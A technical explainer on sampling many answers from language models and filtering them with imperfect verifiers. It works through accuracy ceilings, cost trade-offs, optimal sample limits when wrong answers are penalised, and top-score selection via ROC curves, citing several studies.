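*Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, by Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, reports that Gemini 1.5 Pro overtook a stronger model on popular reasoning benchmarks by generating many answers and checking them itself. The stronger model was o1-Preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length. This result doesn't contradict the experiment on code, because the tasks and the verifier were different, but it is evidence that the experiment's finding isn't a general law about weaker models. It also shows that the verifier need not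 come from a stronger model.

### When the stronger model also gets a verifier

The stronger model can also be sampled repeatedly. With $q = 0.75$, $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$, its ceiling is 96.4%. Two attempts with the verifier reach 87.8%, above the weaker model's ceiling of 69.2%. If the verifier has the same error rates for both models, the model with the higher base rate on a problem always has the higher ceiling on that problem.

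A weaker model can have a higher ceiling than a stronger one if the verifier accepts a larger share of the stronger model's mistakes. Suppose the false-positive rates that Iyengar measured for Vicuna-7B (1.5%) and GPT-4o (31%) applied to a single problem, and all correct programs passed. A model with Vicuna's $f$ and a base rate above about 0.30 would then have a higher ceiling than a model with GPT-4o's $f$ and a base rate of 0.9. This probably exaggerates the effect, because the two models fail on different tasks. In the plot from Stroebl's group, models with higher single-shot accuracy generally also have higher ceilings.

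A strong model doesn't always gain much from extra samples. Stroebl and colleagues found that GPT-4o's accuracy on HumanEval hardly changed with more attempts, which they attribute to how difficulty is split across the tasks. GPT-4o solves most of them nearly every time, so another attempt could help on only a few.

Comparing many samples from the weaker model with one from the stronger model favors the weaker one. If the weaker model still falls short, it will usually lose by more when both are sampled repeatedly. Even if it matches the stronger model's single attempt, sampling the stronger model a few times might give a better result.

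### What a match costs

A weaker model can be unable to match a stronger one and still be the better buy, or be able to match it at an absurd price. Under first-accepted selection with a limit of n samples, the average number of samples drawn is

$$\frac{1-(1-s)^n}{s}$$

Multiplying this by the price of one sample plus one check gives the average cost per problem. Iyengar sets the cost of a sample in proportion to the number of parameters, so a sample from an 8-billion-parameter model costs 1 unit and one from a 70-billion-parameter model costs 8.75. Checking an answer with the simulated verifier costs 0.25. With these prices, and a stronger model that is right 75% of the time, three cases with $t = 0.9$ come out very differently:

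| Weaker model and verifier | Ceiling | Samples allowed | Accuracy | Average cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| p = 0.2, f = 0.05 | 81.8% | 11 | 76.5% | 5.3 |
| p = 0.2, f = 0.1 | 69.2% | no limit | 69.2% | 4.8 |
| p = 0.01, f = 0.001 | 90.1% | 178 | 75.0% | 104 |
| One attempt by the stronger model | – | 1 | 75.0% | 8.75 |

The first system beats the stronger model on both accuracy and cost. The third can match it, but costs twelve times as much.

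The second system can't match the stronger model's accuracy at any budget, but it costs 6.9 units per correct answer, compared with 11.7 for the stronger model. It suits someone who wants the most correct answers for the money and can tolerate wrong ones. It may be the worse choice if wrong answers do damage, because it submits them on 31% of problems, compared with 25% for the stronger model.

Iyengar compared ways of allocating a fixed budget per problem, using the MATH samples that Brown's group released. The correctness labels were real, but the verifier was simulated, with a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate that averaged 10% and varied between problems. One sample from Llama-3-70B exceeds a budget of 4 units, so always using the strongest model yields no answers. Three samples from Llama-3-8B, with one check each, use 3.75 units in total and reach 36% accuracy.

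That result shows that a small model is useful on a tight budget, but not that it can match a large one. The small model is compared with a blank submission, because the strict limit on each problem is too low for a 70B attempt. If money could be moved between problems, the same budget would buy an unchecked 70B attempt on 46% of them, with the rest skipped. Those attempts would have to be right 79% of the time to reach 36% overall.

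On MATH, the strongest-model rule was 12.4 percentage points below the best choice in hindsight, averaged over budgets from 4 to 256 units. It was nearly optimal at large budgets, so the loss came from the small ones. On CodeContests with its real public tests, the rule lost 0.9 points on average, and its difference from Iyengar's planner was not statistically significant.

The choice also depends on how providers price their models. On CodeContests, the strongest model was best when the price per token (a word fragment that models process) was the same for all models or grew with the square root of model size. When price grew faster than that, the rule lost about 0.9 points. Iyengar used these formulas as stand-ins for commercial prices, which the study did not collect.

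Choosing the model with the most correct samples per unit of cost is an even worse rule in most of these tests. It lost 19.8 points on MATH with the simulated verifier and 3.7 on CodeContests with real tests. One likely reason is that it doesn't account for the ceiling. Suppose one model has a base rate of 0.05 and costs 0.25 units per sample, and another has a base rate of 0.15 and costs 1 unit. The first produces more correct samples for the same cost, but with $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$ its ceiling is 32%, compared with 61% for the second.

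Brown and colleagues reported in 2024 that five samples from a cheaper DeepSeek model solved more software issues in SWE-bench Lite than one sample from GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and at a lower cost. Their price comparison indicates how much sampling from a cheaper model can save, but their accuracy comparison again relies on coverage.

Making up for a weaker model at run time can take many more tokens, even without a verifier. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* looks at models that reason for longer before giving a single answer. To reach the same score on a set of graduate-level science questions, a model with a tenth of the training computation needed about 14 times as many tokens (1.6 million instead of 111,300). The page describes this as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the token counts imply about 1.2. Longer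 reasoning changes the base rate itself, so these figures don't measure a verifier's ceiling.

### Calling the stronger model only after rejections

A system can also try the weaker model first and ask the stronger one only if the verifier rejects the first $k$ samples. On a single problem, its accuracy is

$$A\left(1-(1-s)^k\right) + q\,(1-s)^k$$

This is a weighted average of the weaker model's ceiling, $A$, and the stronger model's accuracy, $q$. If $A$ is below $q$, the arrangement saves money but is less accurate than asking the stronger model directly. If $A$ is above $q$, it is more accurate.

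The saving can be worthwhile on a benchmark, because a rejection is a sign that the problem is hard. Take the benchmark with base rates of 0.38 and 0.02 again, with $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.1$, and suppose the stronger model is right on 90% of the easy problems and 30% of the hard ones:

| System | Accuracy | Average cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weaker model until the verifier accepts | 50.1% | 6.9 |
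| Two weaker samples, then the stronger model | 56.7% | 7.1 |
| Stronger model once | 60.0% | 8.75 |

The combination closes about two thirds of the accuracy gap and costs almost the same as unlimited sampling from the weaker model. Most of the gain comes from the hard problems, where the weaker model would otherwise keep sampling until the verifier accepted an answer, usually a wrong one.

On CodeContests, Iyengar simulated a more flexible version that chose the next model after every rejection and moved unspent budget to unsolved problems. With 16 units per problem, it solved 7.8% of them, compared with 7.2% for a fixed mix of models that also moved unspent budget. Averaged over all budgets, switching models added 0.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. For most of these problems, none of the models ever finds a solution, so switching could gain little.

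## Deciding how many samples to draw when wrong answers cost something

Under first-accepted selection, accuracy never falls as n grows, so there is no reason to limit n if only accuracy matters and compute is not a concern. A limit can help when a wrong answer is worse than no answer, because extra samples replace some blanks with correct answers and others with wrong ones, and the harm can outweigh the benefit. For example, if no program is accepted, a programmer still has to write one, but an accepted program with a hidden bug may reach users.

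Suppose a correct submission earns 1 point, a wrong one loses $c$ points and a blank scores 0. Call $c$ the cost ratio. Then

$$\text{net reward} = P(\text{correct submission}) - c \times P(\text{wrong submission})$$

With $c = 0$ this is just verified accuracy.

### Why late acceptances are less reliable

On any one problem, an answer that the verifier accepts on the tenth draw is as likely to be correct as one it accepts on the first, because the draws are independent. Across a set of problems, though, answers accepted on later draws are usually less likely to be correct. Easy problems tend to get an accepted answer within a draw or two, so the problems left after several rejections are mostly hard, and on hard problems more of the accepted answers are wrong.

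Stroebl and colleagues formalize this with the two classes of task behind the previous section's estimate for Llama 3.1 8B: 58% easy ($p = 0.87$) and 42% hard ($p = 0.13$), with $t = 1$ and $f = 0.25$. A single draw has these outcomes:

| Task | Accepted and correct | Accepted and wrong | Rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 87.0% | 3.25% | 9.75% |
| Hard | 13.0% | 21.75% | 65.25% |

By Bayes' rule, the probability that a task is hard after $k$ rejections in a row is

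$$\frac{0.42 \times 0.6525^k}{0.58 \times 0.0975^k + 0.42 \times 0.6525^k}$$

The odds that a task is hard start at 0.42/0.58, or about 0.72. Each rejection multiplies them by 0.6525/0.0975, or about 6.7, so they rise to about 4.8 after one rejection and 32 after two.

| Draw | Tasks still open before it | Hard share of open tasks | Chance that an answer accepted on this draw is correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
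| 1 | 100% | 42% | 83.5% |
| 2 | 33.1% | 82.9% | 58.0% |
| 3 | 18.4% | 97.0% | 41.8% |
| 4 | 11.7% | 99.5% | 38.1% |
| Much later | near 0% | near 100% | 37.4% |

By the third draw, an accepted answer is more likely to be wrong than right. The last row is the upper limit on a hard task.

### The best limit in this example

The net reward for a limit of n is the sum of the contributions from each draw. A task is easy and still open at draw $k$ with probability $0.58 \times 0.0975^{k-1}$, and hard and still open with probability $0.42 \times 0.6525^{k-1}$. Multiplying these by the acceptance probabilities in the first table gives the probabilities of a correct and a wrong submission at that draw.

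| Limit (n) | Correct | Wrong | Precision | Net reward, c = 0.7 | Net reward, c = 1 | Net reward, c = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% | 83.5% | 0.482 | 0.449 | 0.339 |
| 2 | 64.4% | 17.2% | 79.0% | 0.524 | 0.472 | 0.301 |
| 3 | 67.2% | 21.1% | 76.1% | 0.525 | 0.461 | 0.251 |
| 5 | 69.8% | 25.3% | 73.4% | 0.521 | 0.445 | 0.192 |
| No limit | 71.6% | 28.4% | 71.6% | 0.518 | 0.432 | 0.149 |

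As the sample limit rises, accuracy climbs and then levels off, while precision falls until both reach 71.6%. If the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a correct one, the best limit is two samples. If the penalty is twice the reward, the best limit is one. If it is 0.7 times the reward, the best limit is three, though the third sample adds almost nothing.

The formula printed in the appendix by Stroebl and colleagues would give different figures. It correctly multiplies the expected value of draw $k$ on an open task by the chance that the task is still open. But it calculates that chance from the beliefs updated after $k-1$ rejections instead of the original 58% and 42%, so it counts the rejections twice. At the second draw, it gives the share of open tasks as 55.8% instead of 33.1%. With $c = 1$, the net reward without a limit would be about 0.395 instead of 0.432. The error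 doesn't change the best $n$, because it multiplies each draw's value by a positive number, which doesn't change the sign. It may be only a misprint, since their figure shows best limits of three or fewer at these cost ratios, as the table does.

The best limit on the number of draws depends on the cost ratio $c$. A draw is worthwhile if its ratio of correct to wrong acceptances is above $c$. This ratio is 5.07 on the first draw, 1.38 on the second, 0.72 on the third and 0.62 on the fourth, and then settles at 0.598. If $c$ is above 5.07, the system should not attempt these tasks. If $c$ is below 0.598, it should keep sampling until the verifier accepts something, with no limit on n.

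### When another sample is worth drawing

For a single problem whose rates are known, the net reward with a limit of n is

$$\frac{tp - c f(1-p)}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^n\right)$$

The sign of this expression doesn't depend on n, so every extra sample helps if $tp$ is greater than $cf(1-p)$, and every sample, including the first, hurts if it is smaller. Equivalently, sampling helps when the problem's ceiling is above $c/(1+c)$, which is 50% for a cost ratio of 1, 67% for 2, 80% for 4 and 89% for 8. The running example has a ceiling of 69.2%, so it is worth sampling without limit at a cost ratio of 2 but not worth attempting at 4.

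So a limit between one and infinity only makes sense when the system can't tell in advance which problems are hard. In that case $p$ in the rule becomes $\bar p$, the average base rate of the problems still open, and the system should draw again while

$$t\,\bar p > c f (1-\bar p)$$

If samples cost money, the left side must exceed the right by at least the price of one sample and one check, in the same units as the reward. In the two-class example with $c = 1$, a second draw on an open task gains 0.071 on average, so it is worth at most about 7% of the value of a correct answer.

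If $t$ and $f$ are the same on every problem and $t$ is larger, it is safe to stop the first time the inequality fails, because no later draw can gain on average. *More Bang for the Buck* (Meir, Keidar and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under those conditions, each rejection lowers the chance of accepting a correct answer on the next draw, however much difficulty varies across problems. The average base rate of the open problems must then be falling too, so the chance of accepting a wrong answer rises.

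The result can reverse if the false-positive rate varies between problems. In the earlier example, every problem has $p = 0.2$ and $t = 0.9$, with $f = 0$ on half of them and $f = 0.2$ on the other half. Problems with $f = 0.2$ tend to have an answer accepted sooner because some of their wrong answers pass, so later acceptances come increasingly from problems with $f = 0$. An answer accepted on the first draw is correct 69% of the time, one accepted on the fifth 79% and one accepted on the tenth 90%. It is therefore worth comparing the accuracy of early and late acceptances in the pilot.

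The rule also assumes that a blank carries no penalty. If a blank carries a penalty $d$, the rule still holds with $c$ replaced by $(c-d)/(1+d)$. With $c = 4$ and $d = 1$, the effective ratio is only 1.5. If a blank is as bad as a wrong answer, the effective ratio is zero and sampling is always worthwhile.

If the verifier gives scores, raising the pass mark on later draws is an alternative to stopping. Before the third draw in the two-class example, the average base rate of open tasks is 0.15, so at $c = 1$ the draw is worthwhile only if $t/f$ is above 5.6, and the verifier's ratio is 4. A stricter mark with $t = 0.6$ and $f = 0.05$ has a ratio of 12, which would make the third draw worthwhile again. Iyengar found a similar pattern for software agents even without a penalty for wrong answers. The planner used no filter with one attempt, a lenient pass mark with two and a stricter one with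 four or more.

### A formula for a continuous range of difficulty

Real problems don't come in two classes. A beta distribution of base rates, with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$, leads to a simple answer when $t = 1$. The verifier then rejects only wrong samples, and each rejection adds one to $\beta$. On draw $k$, the ratio of correct to wrong acceptances is

$$\frac{\alpha}{f(\beta + k - 1)}$$

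and the best n is the largest whole number below $\alpha/(cf) - \beta + 1$, or zero if there is none.

The distribution that matched Hou's results on GSM8K had parameters of about 0.49 and 1.84. With that spread of difficulty, the best limits are:

| False-positive rate (f) | c = 1 | c = 2 | c = 4 | c = 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 48 | 23 | 11 | 5 |
| 0.1% | 489 | 244 | 121 | 60 |

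Apart from the small correction for $\beta$, the best limit is inversely proportional to both the cost ratio and the false-positive rate. Drawing fewer than ten samples is therefore reasonable advice for a weak test suite but bad advice for a very good one. The bottom row is rough because it depends on how many problems have base rates well below 1%, and Hou's 32 samples per question provide little information about that.

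### The cost-ratio experiment

Stroebl and colleagues also measured the effect directly, without assuming any distribution of difficulty. They used the same HumanEval set-up as in their comparison with GPT-4o, with 200 samples per task. For each limit up to 200, a task scored 1 if the first passing program was correct, lost 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 points if it was wrong, and scored 0 if nothing passed. They shuffled the order of the samples 1,000 times and averaged the results. (The shuffling removes the luck of the order, but every repetition uses the same tasks and the same 200 programs.)

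At a cost ratio of 4, the best limit was five samples or fewer for all four models shown, which came from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. At high enough ratios, the best limit was zero. In the two-class model with a ratio of 10, it was zero for almost every model fitted.

The decline was faster for some models than for others. For Llama 3.1 70B, the share of wrong answers rose steeply as the sample limit increased. It rose much more gradually for the Code Llama and Command models, whose best limits were much higher, especially at low cost ratios. Stroebl and colleagues write that they could not find an intuitive reason for this difference.

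A more even spread of difficulty would have that effect. If base rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with $t = 1$ and $f = 0.25$, the ratio of correct to wrong acceptances is 4 on the first draw, then 2, 1.33 and 1 on the next three. The ratio starts lower than in the two-class example and falls more slowly, because the model solves fewer tasks on the first try and more after a few tries. At $c = 1$ the third sample is still worth drawing, and the fourth breaks even. Nobody seems to have tested whether this explains the Code Llama curves. Tests that are more lenient on some tasks than on others could also contribute.

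Someone with a marked pilot can get the same curve without any shuffling. Suppose a problem has $m$ samples, of which the verifier accepted $x$ correct and $y$ wrong ones. Over all possible orders, its average net reward with a limit of n is exactly

$$\frac{x - c\,y}{x+y}\left(1 - \binom{m-x-y}{n}\Big/\binom{m}{n}\right)$$

The second factor is the chance that n samples picked from the pilot include at least one accepted sample. For the problem with 18 correct and 8 wrong acceptances among 100 samples, the product of the two factors is 0.30 at n = 5 and $c = 1$. The curve is the average of this product over all problems, counting any problem with no accepted samples as zero.

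Choosing $c$ is the hard part. Stroebl and colleagues give no evidence on which ratio applies to any real deployment, and say only that it may be far above 1 where bugs create security holes. Wrong answers differ in severity. The team read ten programs that had passed the original tests but failed the larger suites, and found logical errors, mishandled edge cases and code too slow for large inputs. The wrong programs that passed also followed style instructions, such as rules for naming variables and commenting lines, less often. Bugs are probably harder to find in code that is harder to read, though the study didn't measure the effort of repairing them.

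### Human review of early and late acceptances

The re-marking experiment in *Mining or Synthesis?* measured this effect in mathematics. Qwen3-8B wrote up to eight solutions per problem, and a program accepted those whose final answer matched the reference answer. The researchers grouped problems by how many attempts it took to get both an accepted and a rejected solution, then sampled 100 accepted solutions from each group. Three mathematicians with doctorates reviewed the sampled solutions without knowing which group each came from.

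| Attempts needed | Accepted solutions judged faulty |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 28% |
| 3–4 | 35% |
| 5–8 | 49% |

With 100 solutions per group, the rise from the first group to the last is 21 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 8 to 34. The middle group can't be reliably distinguished from the first. Two judge models each reviewed 1,000 solutions per group and found lower levels that also rose, from 12% to 24% for one and from 7% to 13% for the other.

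Under the paper's instructions to the judge models, a solution is faulty if its conclusion is wrong or incomplete, if its reasoning contains a serious error or an unjustified leap, or if its answer is correct but has no reliable derivation. Since the program had already compared the final answers with the reference, many of the faulty solutions presumably had the right answer and bad reasoning. The 49% figure is therefore much too high an estimate of the wrong share for someone who needs only the final number. It is closer to right for someone who will use the whole argument, for instance to train another model. The groups also leave out problems where the first two solutions both passed, which are probably the easiest.

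The same paper proves that the expected wrong share rises with the number of attempts before the first acceptance, assuming $t = 1$, a constant $f$ and base rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. Under those assumptions, the wrong share when the first acceptance comes on draw $k$ is $fk/(1+fk)$. With $f = 0.25$, it is 20% on the first draw, 50% on the fourth and 67% on the eighth, and it approaches 100% as $k$ grows. In the two-class example it approaches only 63%, because no task there has a base rate below 0.13. The wrong share among very late acceptances therefore depends on whether some problems are nearly impossible for the model.

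In a second experiment, *Mining or Synthesis?* deliberately damaged the verifier by replacing the reference answers of a fifth of the problems with "0". On those problems, the model found a solution that matched the false answer 4.3% of the time with two samples per problem and 28.1% of the time with sixteen. A matching solution there is almost always wrong, so drawing more samples mainly made the verifier more likely to accept a wrong answer.

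### Stopping early and spending the savings

Iyengar measured how much budget a system saves by stopping at the first acceptance, using draws simulated from the measured rates for each CodeContests problem. The system could either keep the savings or spend them on problems that had no accepted answer yet:

| Budget per problem | Fixed plan: accuracy | Stop and keep the savings: accuracy | Share of budget spent | Stop and spend the savings on open problems: accuracy |
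| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 2.90% | 2.82% | 95% | 2.98% |
| 16 | 7.14% | 6.90% | 93% | 7.16% |
| 64 | 11.04% | 10.91% | 85% | 11.68% |
| 256 | 15.31% | 15.21% | 75% | 16.03% |

Using the savings on open problems gained about 0.37 percentage points on average. With the model switching from the previous section added, the gain over the fixed plan was 0.56 points (95% interval 0.30 to 0.80).

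These results count only correct answers. When wrong answers are penalized, using leftover samples on tasks that have no accepted answer yet can be a mistake, because acceptances are least reliable on those tasks. Take 100 tasks from the two-class example, with an allowance of two samples each. Stopping at the first acceptance uses about 133 of the 200 samples, and the remaining 67 are more than enough to continue on every open task until the verifier accepts an answer. Continuing adds about 7 correct submissions and 11 wrong ones. Accuracy rises from 64.4% to 71.6%, but at a cost ratio of 1 the system would have done better to leave the remaining samples unused.

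These draws are better used on new problems, if there are any. At $c = 1$, the first draw on a new problem in this example gains 0.449 on average, the second gains 0.071 and the third loses 0.060. Meir and colleagues turn this into a procedure that attempts every problem once, drops those with an accepted answer, and repeats with the rest. They prove that if $t$ and $f$ are the same for every problem and $t$ is above $f$, no other way of distributing the same number of independent attempts produces more correct acceptances in expectation. This order also suits someone who is penalized for wrong answers, because the chance of a wrong acceptance rises with each round. The best limit on draws per problem then becomes the number of rounds to run.

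In a simulation with Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, the verifier accepted 5% of wrong answers and rejected 5% of correct ones. With an average budget of one attempt per problem, sampling in rounds across the problems produced correct accepted answers on 60.6% of them. Sampling each problem until the verifier accepted an answer before starting the next reached only 21.9%, because a few hard problems used up most of the budget. At five attempts per problem, both methods reached about 84%, since the order of attempts doesn't change the maximum achievable share.

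When the budget was small, the problem-by-problem order did better with a worse verifier. At one attempt per problem, it reached 9.3% with a perfect verifier and 25.5% with one that had an 8% error rate for both wrong acceptances and wrong rejections. Wrong acceptances made the system move on from hard problems, so it had attempts left for easier ones. This gain disappears once wrong answers are penalized.

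## Selecting by highest score instead of pass or fail

Top-score selection submits the highest-scoring of the n samples, so the pass/fail formula doesn't apply. As n grows, the submitted answer increasingly comes from the extreme top of the score range, and accuracy tends to the precision of answers there rather than the average precision of all answers above a pass mark.

Iyengar derives the accuracy of top-score selection for one problem, assuming that the samples and their scores are independent. Suppose the verifier gives marks from a short scale, such as grades. Let $R_b$ be the probability that a random sample gets mark $b$ or lower, and let $c_b$ be the share of samples with mark $b$ that are correct. The best mark among n samples is $b$ or lower with probability $R_b^n$, so it is exactly $b$ with probability $R_b^n - R_{b-1}^n$. If the system breaks ties at random, its accuracy is

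$$B_n = \sum_b \left(R_b^n - R_{b-1}^n\right) c_b$$

With enough samples, at least one almost certainly gets the top mark, so $B_n$ tends to the precision of the top mark.

For continuous scores without ties, let $g_c$ and $g_w$ be the score densities of correct and wrong answers, and $H(y)$ the probability that a random sample scores below $y$. A particular sample is correct and wins with score $y$ if it is correct, scores $y$, and the other $n-1$ samples all score lower. Adding this up over all scores and all n samples gives

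$$B_n = n\,p\int g_c(y)\,H(y)^{n-1}\,dy$$

The limit is then the value that the precision at a single score,

$$\frac{p\,g_c(y)}{p\,g_c(y)+(1-p)\,g_w(y)},$$

approaches at the upper end of the range. (If it doesn't settle on a value there, no ceiling of this form exists.)

### Three verifiers that look alike at first

Comparing three verifiers shows how much the top of the score range matters. Each scores answers to a problem with $p = 0.2$ and has an AUC between 81% and 82%. AUC is the probability that a random correct answer scores higher than a random wrong one, counting ties as half.

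One verifier gives grades:

| Grade | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Share correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 60% | 10% | 60.0% |
| B | 30% | 35% | 17.6% |
| C | 10% | 55% | 4.3% |

Among 100 samples, 12 correct and 8 wrong answers get an A, so the limit is 12/20, or 60%.

Another verifier gives normally distributed scores, with a mean of 0 for wrong answers, a mean of 1.25 for correct ones, and a standard deviation of 1 for both. The ratio $g_c/g_w$ then grows exponentially with the score, so very high scores almost always belong to correct answers, and accuracy approaches 100% as n grows.

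The remaining verifier's scores are also normally distributed, but they vary more for wrong answers. Correct answers average 2 with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong ones average 0 with a standard deviation of 2. About half of the answers scoring near 2.7 are correct. A score of 6 is four standard deviations above the average for correct answers but only three above the average for wrong ones, and just one answer in 67 with that score is correct. This share keeps falling toward zero as scores rise, so the accuracy of choosing the highest-scoring answer also approaches zero as n grows.

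| Samples (n) | Grades | Equal spread | Wider spread for wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 2 | 30.1% | 30.0% | 30.1% |
| 8 | 52.9% | 53.5% | 40.3% |
| 64 | 60.0% | 80.6% | 21.3% |
| 1,000 | 60.0% | 94.0% | 1.6% |
| No limit | 60% | 100% | 0% |

With the third verifier, accuracy peaks at about 40% at six to eight samples and then falls. First-accepted selection would avoid this decline. With a pass mark of 2, the same verifier accepts 50% of correct answers and 16% of wrong ones, so accuracy would rise to 44% and stay there.

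A finer scale can change the limit because it changes which answers get the top score. If the grading verifier also gave an A+ to 20% of correct answers and 1% of wrong ones, the limit would be 83% instead of 60%. But only about 5% of samples would get an A+, so accuracy would approach the new limit more slowly.

### Reading the limit off the ROC curve

A verifier's ROC curve plots $t$ against $f$ for each pass mark. If the pass mark is above every score, the verifier accepts nothing, so the point is at the origin. Lowering the mark moves the point up and to the right.

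For a fixed pass mark, acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by $t/f$, which is the slope of a straight line from the origin to that mark's point on the curve. The limit for top-score selection depends instead on the slope of the curve itself at the origin. Dorner and colleagues prove that if this slope is $k$, the limit is

$$\frac{pk}{pk+(1-p)}$$

In the grades example, the curve starts with a straight segment from the origin to the point for grade A, where $f = 0.1$ and $t = 0.6$. Its slope is 6, which turns odds of 1 to 4 into 6 to 4, or 60%. Accepting both A and B gives $f = 0.45$ and $t = 0.9$. The line from the origin to that point has a slope of 2, so the ceiling with that pass mark is 33%.

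The curve for the equal-spread verifier is infinitely steep at the origin, while the curve for the erratic verifier is flat there. If some correct answers outscore every wrong one, the curve meets the vertical axis above the origin, and accuracy approaches 100% as n grows.

A ROC curve is concave if its slope never increases from left to right, so answers with higher scores are at least as likely to be correct as those with lower scores. Dorner's group proves that with a concave curve, top-score accuracy on a problem never falls as n grows. Its limit is also at least as high as the ceiling for any fixed pass mark, because no line from the origin to a point on a concave curve is steeper than the curve's initial slope. When answers are either right or wrong, accuracy can fall with more sampling only if the curve is not concave, as with the erratic verifier.

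### Comparing the two rules at equal cost

Dorner and colleagues also compare top-score selection with rejection sampling, their name for first-accepted selection with no limit on the number of draws. They set the pass mark so that the acceptance rate is $1/n$ and rejection sampling draws n samples on average. If the ROC curve is concave, rejection sampling is then at least as accurate as top-score selection from n samples.

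In the grades example, rejection sampling that accepts only an A draws five samples on average and is right 60% of the time. Picking the best of exactly five samples is right 45.8% of the time, because a third of those batches contain no A. Rejection sampling stops as soon as it draws an A, which leaves more draws for the runs where none has appeared.

That advantage depends on there being no limit on the number of draws. If the system must stop after five samples and submit nothing when there is no A, its accuracy is 40.3%, below the 45.8% for top-score selection, though it draws fewer samples, 3.4 on average. Top-score selection also lets the operator set the number of samples directly and generate them all at the same time.

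Rejection sampling and top-score selection approach the same accuracy as computation increases. Rejection sampling does so as the pass mark rises until the verifier accepts almost no answers, which moves the verifier's point on the ROC curve towards the origin. Drawing more samples at a fixed pass mark doesn't move that point. With letter grades, the pass mark can't be stricter than A, so rejection sampling reaches its limit of 60% accuracy at an average of five draws.

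Dorner's group compared rejection sampling with top-score selection on two sets of math problems, GSM8K and MATH500. Qwen3-1.7B wrote the answers, and two larger Qwen3 models, with 4 and 32 billion parameters, scored them from 0 to 10. The group averaged five scores per answer to reduce ties, limited rejection sampling to 25 draws, and counted a blank as wrong. Rejection sampling was more accurate at small budgets, and top-score selection caught up at larger ones. These results suggest that the theorem's ranking can hold for a whole benchmark with a single pass mark, although the proof covers only one problem at a time.

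The same limit may apply to training a model against a verifier. Reinforcement learning often rewards answers that the verifier accepts and penalizes the model for moving away from its original behavior. Dorner and colleagues prove that, as this penalty shrinks to zero, the best possible trained model produces the same mix of answers as rejection sampling from the original model. An imperfect verifier would then limit both to the same accuracy. However, this result describes the optimum for a single prompt. Actual training may not reach that optimum, and what the model learns from other prompts may also affect its answers.

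### Why small runs don't reveal the limit

At n = 2, top-score accuracy depends on the verifier only through its AUC:

$$B_2 = p^2 + 2p(1-p)\times \text{AUC}$$

With two samples, the selected answer is correct if both are correct, or if only one is and the verifier scores it higher than the other. The three verifiers are therefore nearly tied. Even with eight samples, the first two differ by only 0.6 points, although their accuracy limits are 60% and 100%.

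For general n, Dorner and colleagues write the accuracy as an integral over the whole ROC curve:

$$B_n = 1-(1-p)\,n\int_0^1 (1-s)^{n-1}\,df$$

Here $s$ is the acceptance rate at the pass mark whose false-positive rate is $f$. For large $n$, $(1-s)^{n-1}$ is close to zero unless $s$ is tiny, so only the part of the curve near the origin matters. That part has little weight when $n$ is small.

Their proof that extrapolation can fail changes the curve only near the origin. For example, if one wrong answer in 10,000 exploits a flaw in the equal-spread verifier and outscores all other answers, accuracy with 100 samples changes by less than one percentage point. With 100,000 samples, a batch contains about eight such answers, so the submission is almost always wrong. The limit drops from 100% to zero. A similarly small change to the highest scores can also raise a lower limit to 100%.

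Knowing that the curve is concave rules out a later fall but doesn't give a useful upper limit. For rejection sampling, if accuracy is still rising at the largest budget tested, it could level off anywhere from the accuracy already reached to 100%.

Experiments on single questions showed this divergence. On one GSM8K question, different verifiers gave almost identical top-score accuracy up to three samples and then diverged. On the whole GSM8K test set, the two larger Qwen3 models were equally good verifiers at low budgets but not at high ones. The ROC formulas closely predicted accuracy on individual questions, but Dorner's group used the same 1,000 answers per question to estimate the ROC curves and to simulate the selection. The close fit supports the formulas but doesn't show that an ROC curve measured on one batch of answers predicts accuracy on another.

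### Evidence from software and science questions

Iyengar compared pass marks with top-score selection on 492 issues from SWE-bench Verified. The comparison used 22 attempts per issue by one software agent and the same language-model judge as in the forecasting tests. The options were no filter or a pass mark of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7, with one to sixteen attempts.

The drop from 32.5% to 25.1% with a single attempt happened because the 0.5 pass mark rejected 23% of the correct patches. Top-score selection avoids this loss because it always submits a patch, even when there is only one. With two or more attempts, top-score selection beat every pass mark tested. Compared with using the best pass mark for each number of attempts, always using 0.5 averaged 2.62 points lower, and submitting a random attempt without a filter averaged 3.58 points lower.

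This result is consistent with the theorem in favor of rejection sampling, because Iyengar gave both rules the same maximum number of attempts, not the same average, and counted blanks as failures, as in the five-sample grades example. Top-score selection probably also benefited from comparing patches only within an issue, since the verifier was more lenient on easy issues and no single pass mark suited them all. A pass mark could still be the better choice if a blank does less harm than a wrong patch. The experiment also allowed at most sixteen attempts, too few to detect a rare kind of wrong patch that outscores everything else.

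Choosing the answer with the highest score can work better than accept-or-reject verdicts on one subject and worse on another. Iyengar also tested a score from a project called Weaver, which combines many weak verifiers into one number, on answers written by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. With 4 to 64 samples, the highest-scoring answer was right on 86–93% of MATH-500 problems, compared with about 81% when language-model judges accepted or rejected answers. On GPQA's science questions, the highest-scoring answer was right only about 43% of the time. Asking one randomly chosen judge about each answer and submitting one of the accepted answers was right 46–49% of the time, even though it used fewer verifiers per answer.

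### Marking the highest-scoring answers

Neither AUC nor overall accuracy is enough to choose a verifier for top-score selection. Suppose a screening verifier passes every correct answer and rejects 60% of wrong ones, but cannot rank the answers that pass. A selective verifier gives its top mark to only 10% of correct answers and 0.1% of wrong ones, and cannot rank the rest. With $p = 0.2$, top-score selection gives:

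| Samples (n) | Screening verifier (AUC 80%) | Selective verifier (AUC 55%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 29.6% | 21.6% |
| 8 | 38.4% | 30.4% |
| 32 | 38.5% | 56.5% |
| 200 | 38.5% | 95.0% |
| No limit | 38.5% | 96.2% |

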